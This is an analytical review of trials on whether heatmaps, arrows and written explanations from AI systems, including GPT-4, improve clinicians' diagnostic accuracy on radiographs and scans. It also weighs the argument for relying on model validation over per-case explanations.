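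Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared explained with unexplained advice. The 223 participants were 106 radiologists and 117 doctors from internal or emergency medicine. Each reviewed eight cases that came with a written diagnosis as advice, and for four of them, arrows on the radiograph also pointed to the finding. A senior radiologist prepared both the advice and the arrows. About half the participants were told that the advice came from an AI system, and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

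The arrows improved non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 points (p = 0.042). Radiologists improved by 3.4 points, which was not significant (p = 0.12), perhaps because they were already right in most cases. Non-radiologists whose advice had arrows and was labelled as coming from an AI reached 86.8% accuracy, close to the 88.0% of radiologists whose advice had no arrows and was labelled as coming from a human colleague. This could matter for doctors who have to act before a radiologist has read the film, as often happens at night or in rural hospitals.

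However, the advice was always correct, and Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate if the participant agreed with it. A participant who accepted all the advice without opening the radiographs would have scored 100%, so the trial cannot distinguish better diagnosis from greater compliance. The team chose this design to test an ideal situation, and calls for studies of what explanations do when the advice is wrong. In their earlier experiment with the same cases, participants had often failed to reject wrong advice. Outside radiology, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain from explanations, but its cases also came only with correct advice.

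The evidence from radiographs is narrower than the number of participants suggests. The Johns Hopkins experiment and Gaube and colleagues' study both took their cases from the same earlier work by Gaube's group, and Gaube and colleagues could analyse only six of their eight cases. They excluded one because the radiograph was normal, leaving nothing for an arrow to mark, and the other because a technical fault had removed the arrows.

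### Newer evidence from readers

Few studies have tested how computed heatmaps affect readers. The 2026 systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans in three successive conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. If every surgeon read every scan, it amounts to about seven more correct readings out of 875. The heatmap condition came last, so practice could explain a gain this small.

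The review rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) found 14 studies of explanation methods for breast imaging published up to January 2026. None had tested whether the explanations changed readers' decisions, and five had assessed the explanations only by whether they looked plausible.

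*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, which tested explanations in words. The trial randomised 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, by then an old model. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The table shows changes in percentage points compared with radiologists who worked alone, and how often radiologists followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis was wrong.

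| Output | Change in accuracy (95% interval) | GPT-4's own accuracy | Followed wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with reasons | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% (first on the list) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last column separate cases in which GPT-4's explanation was correct from those in which it was wrong too.

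Step-by-step reasoning was 7.2 points better than the bare diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support this, because radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. Part of the gain may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it did not. When the team kept only the cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. They point out that this also removed the cases where the kind of output could make the most difference.

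The result is hard to apply to heatmaps. A radiologist can check a written statement about a scan, such as that a mass has a calcified rim, but has to guess what the network found in a coloured region.

Reviews that count studies across medicine find that explanations have no consistent effect on accuracy. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no detectable difference in six and worsened it in two. Counting studies this way gives small and large studies equal weight, and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

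The same review found that explanations raised trust or related attitudes in four studies, lowered them in three and had no effect in three. Some of the decreases were desirable because the explanation accompanied wrong advice. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024) reports that trust rose in four of seven imaging studies. In one of the experiments it covers, 70% of the pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. This percentage doesn't show whether the added trust was warranted, which depends on whether the model was accurate or biased.

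### The case for relying on validation

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam set out the main argument against showing explanations to clinicians in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They accept that explanation methods can help describe how a model behaves across many patients, but they object to relying on them for a single patient. An explanation of one prediction is an approximation, and the doctor usually has no measure of how good it is. Even an accurate heatmap shows only where the evidence was, so the doctor has to guess why it mattered. Doctors will tend to assume that the network found what they would have found, and so be reassured without justification. The three conclude that hospitals should base their confidence on thorough validation, meaning tests of how often the model is right and for which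 patients.

*To explain or not to explain?* (2022) argues that health professionals often care more about whether a source of information is reliable than about how it produces that information. Doctors who order a blood test, for example, seldom know the chemistry behind it, but they can know its error rate.

Jabbour's trial supports the claim about reassurance, because most of the harm from the biased model remained when the heatmaps were plainly wrong. But validation can't reassure anyone about an individual patient either, because knowing that a network is right 90% of the time doesn't reveal which patients are in the other 10%. External tests can also miss shortcuts such as the chest drain, so the argument for validation is convincing only if it includes the patients for whom a shortcut would fail. In her interview with The Hospitalist, Jabbour also recommended that researchers look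 for biased behaviour before a model reaches clinicians.

One reply is that explanations expose faulty models. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. If visiting habits changed, its predictions could go wrong. The article also cites DeGrave's COVID-19 study, in which heatmaps highlighted laterality markers. These examples are good reasons for developers to use explanations, a use that Ghassemi and her co-authors do not dispute, but they are weaker reasons to show a heatmap with every result. A developer can compare thousands of maps and then edit the images to test a suspicion, whereas the doctors in the Johns Hopkins experiment spent about 20 seconds on each piece of advice.

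Defenders of heatmaps can also argue that marking a finding helps when the advice is correct. The best evidence is the trial by Gaube and colleagues, which Ghassemi co-authored. An arrow pointing to a small finding probably does help someone who rarely reads radiographs. But radiologists placed the arrows in that trial, and Grad-CAM's highest point often misses the finding entirely. A network trained to locate the finding, as Arun and colleagues recommend, would be a better tool for showing doctors where to look.

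The benefit also has to outweigh any harm when the advice is wrong. By the formula for overall accuracy, a gain of 5.7 points with correct advice outweighs a loss of up to 22.8 points with wrong advice if the advice is wrong in one case in five, but only up to 5.7 points if it is wrong in half. Neither Jabbour's trial nor the Johns Hopkins experiment found that pointing to a region made wrong advice significantly more harmful, so it is not well established that heatmaps actively mislead clinicians reading chest radiographs, but evidence that they protect against wrong advice is also lacking. A more demanding trial would randomise radiologists to read with or without computed heatmaps from a network known to rely on drains, and would include patients whose lung has re-expanded around a drain still in place.

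Finally, regulators and experts want developers to provide explanations. The US Food and Drug Administration has called for developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review its reasoning, according to Malcom and Smith. International consensus guidance on trustworthy AI in health care lists explainability among its six principles, as Chapagai and colleagues note. These documents give developers a reason to provide explanations, but they don't establish that heatmaps help clinicians review a model's reasoning. Jabbour's team let clinicians review a model's reasoning with heatmaps chosen to make the fault obvious, and accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The problem may not be specific to images. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) cites a study of psychiatric prescribing in which explanations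 did not protect doctors from deliberately poor recommendations.
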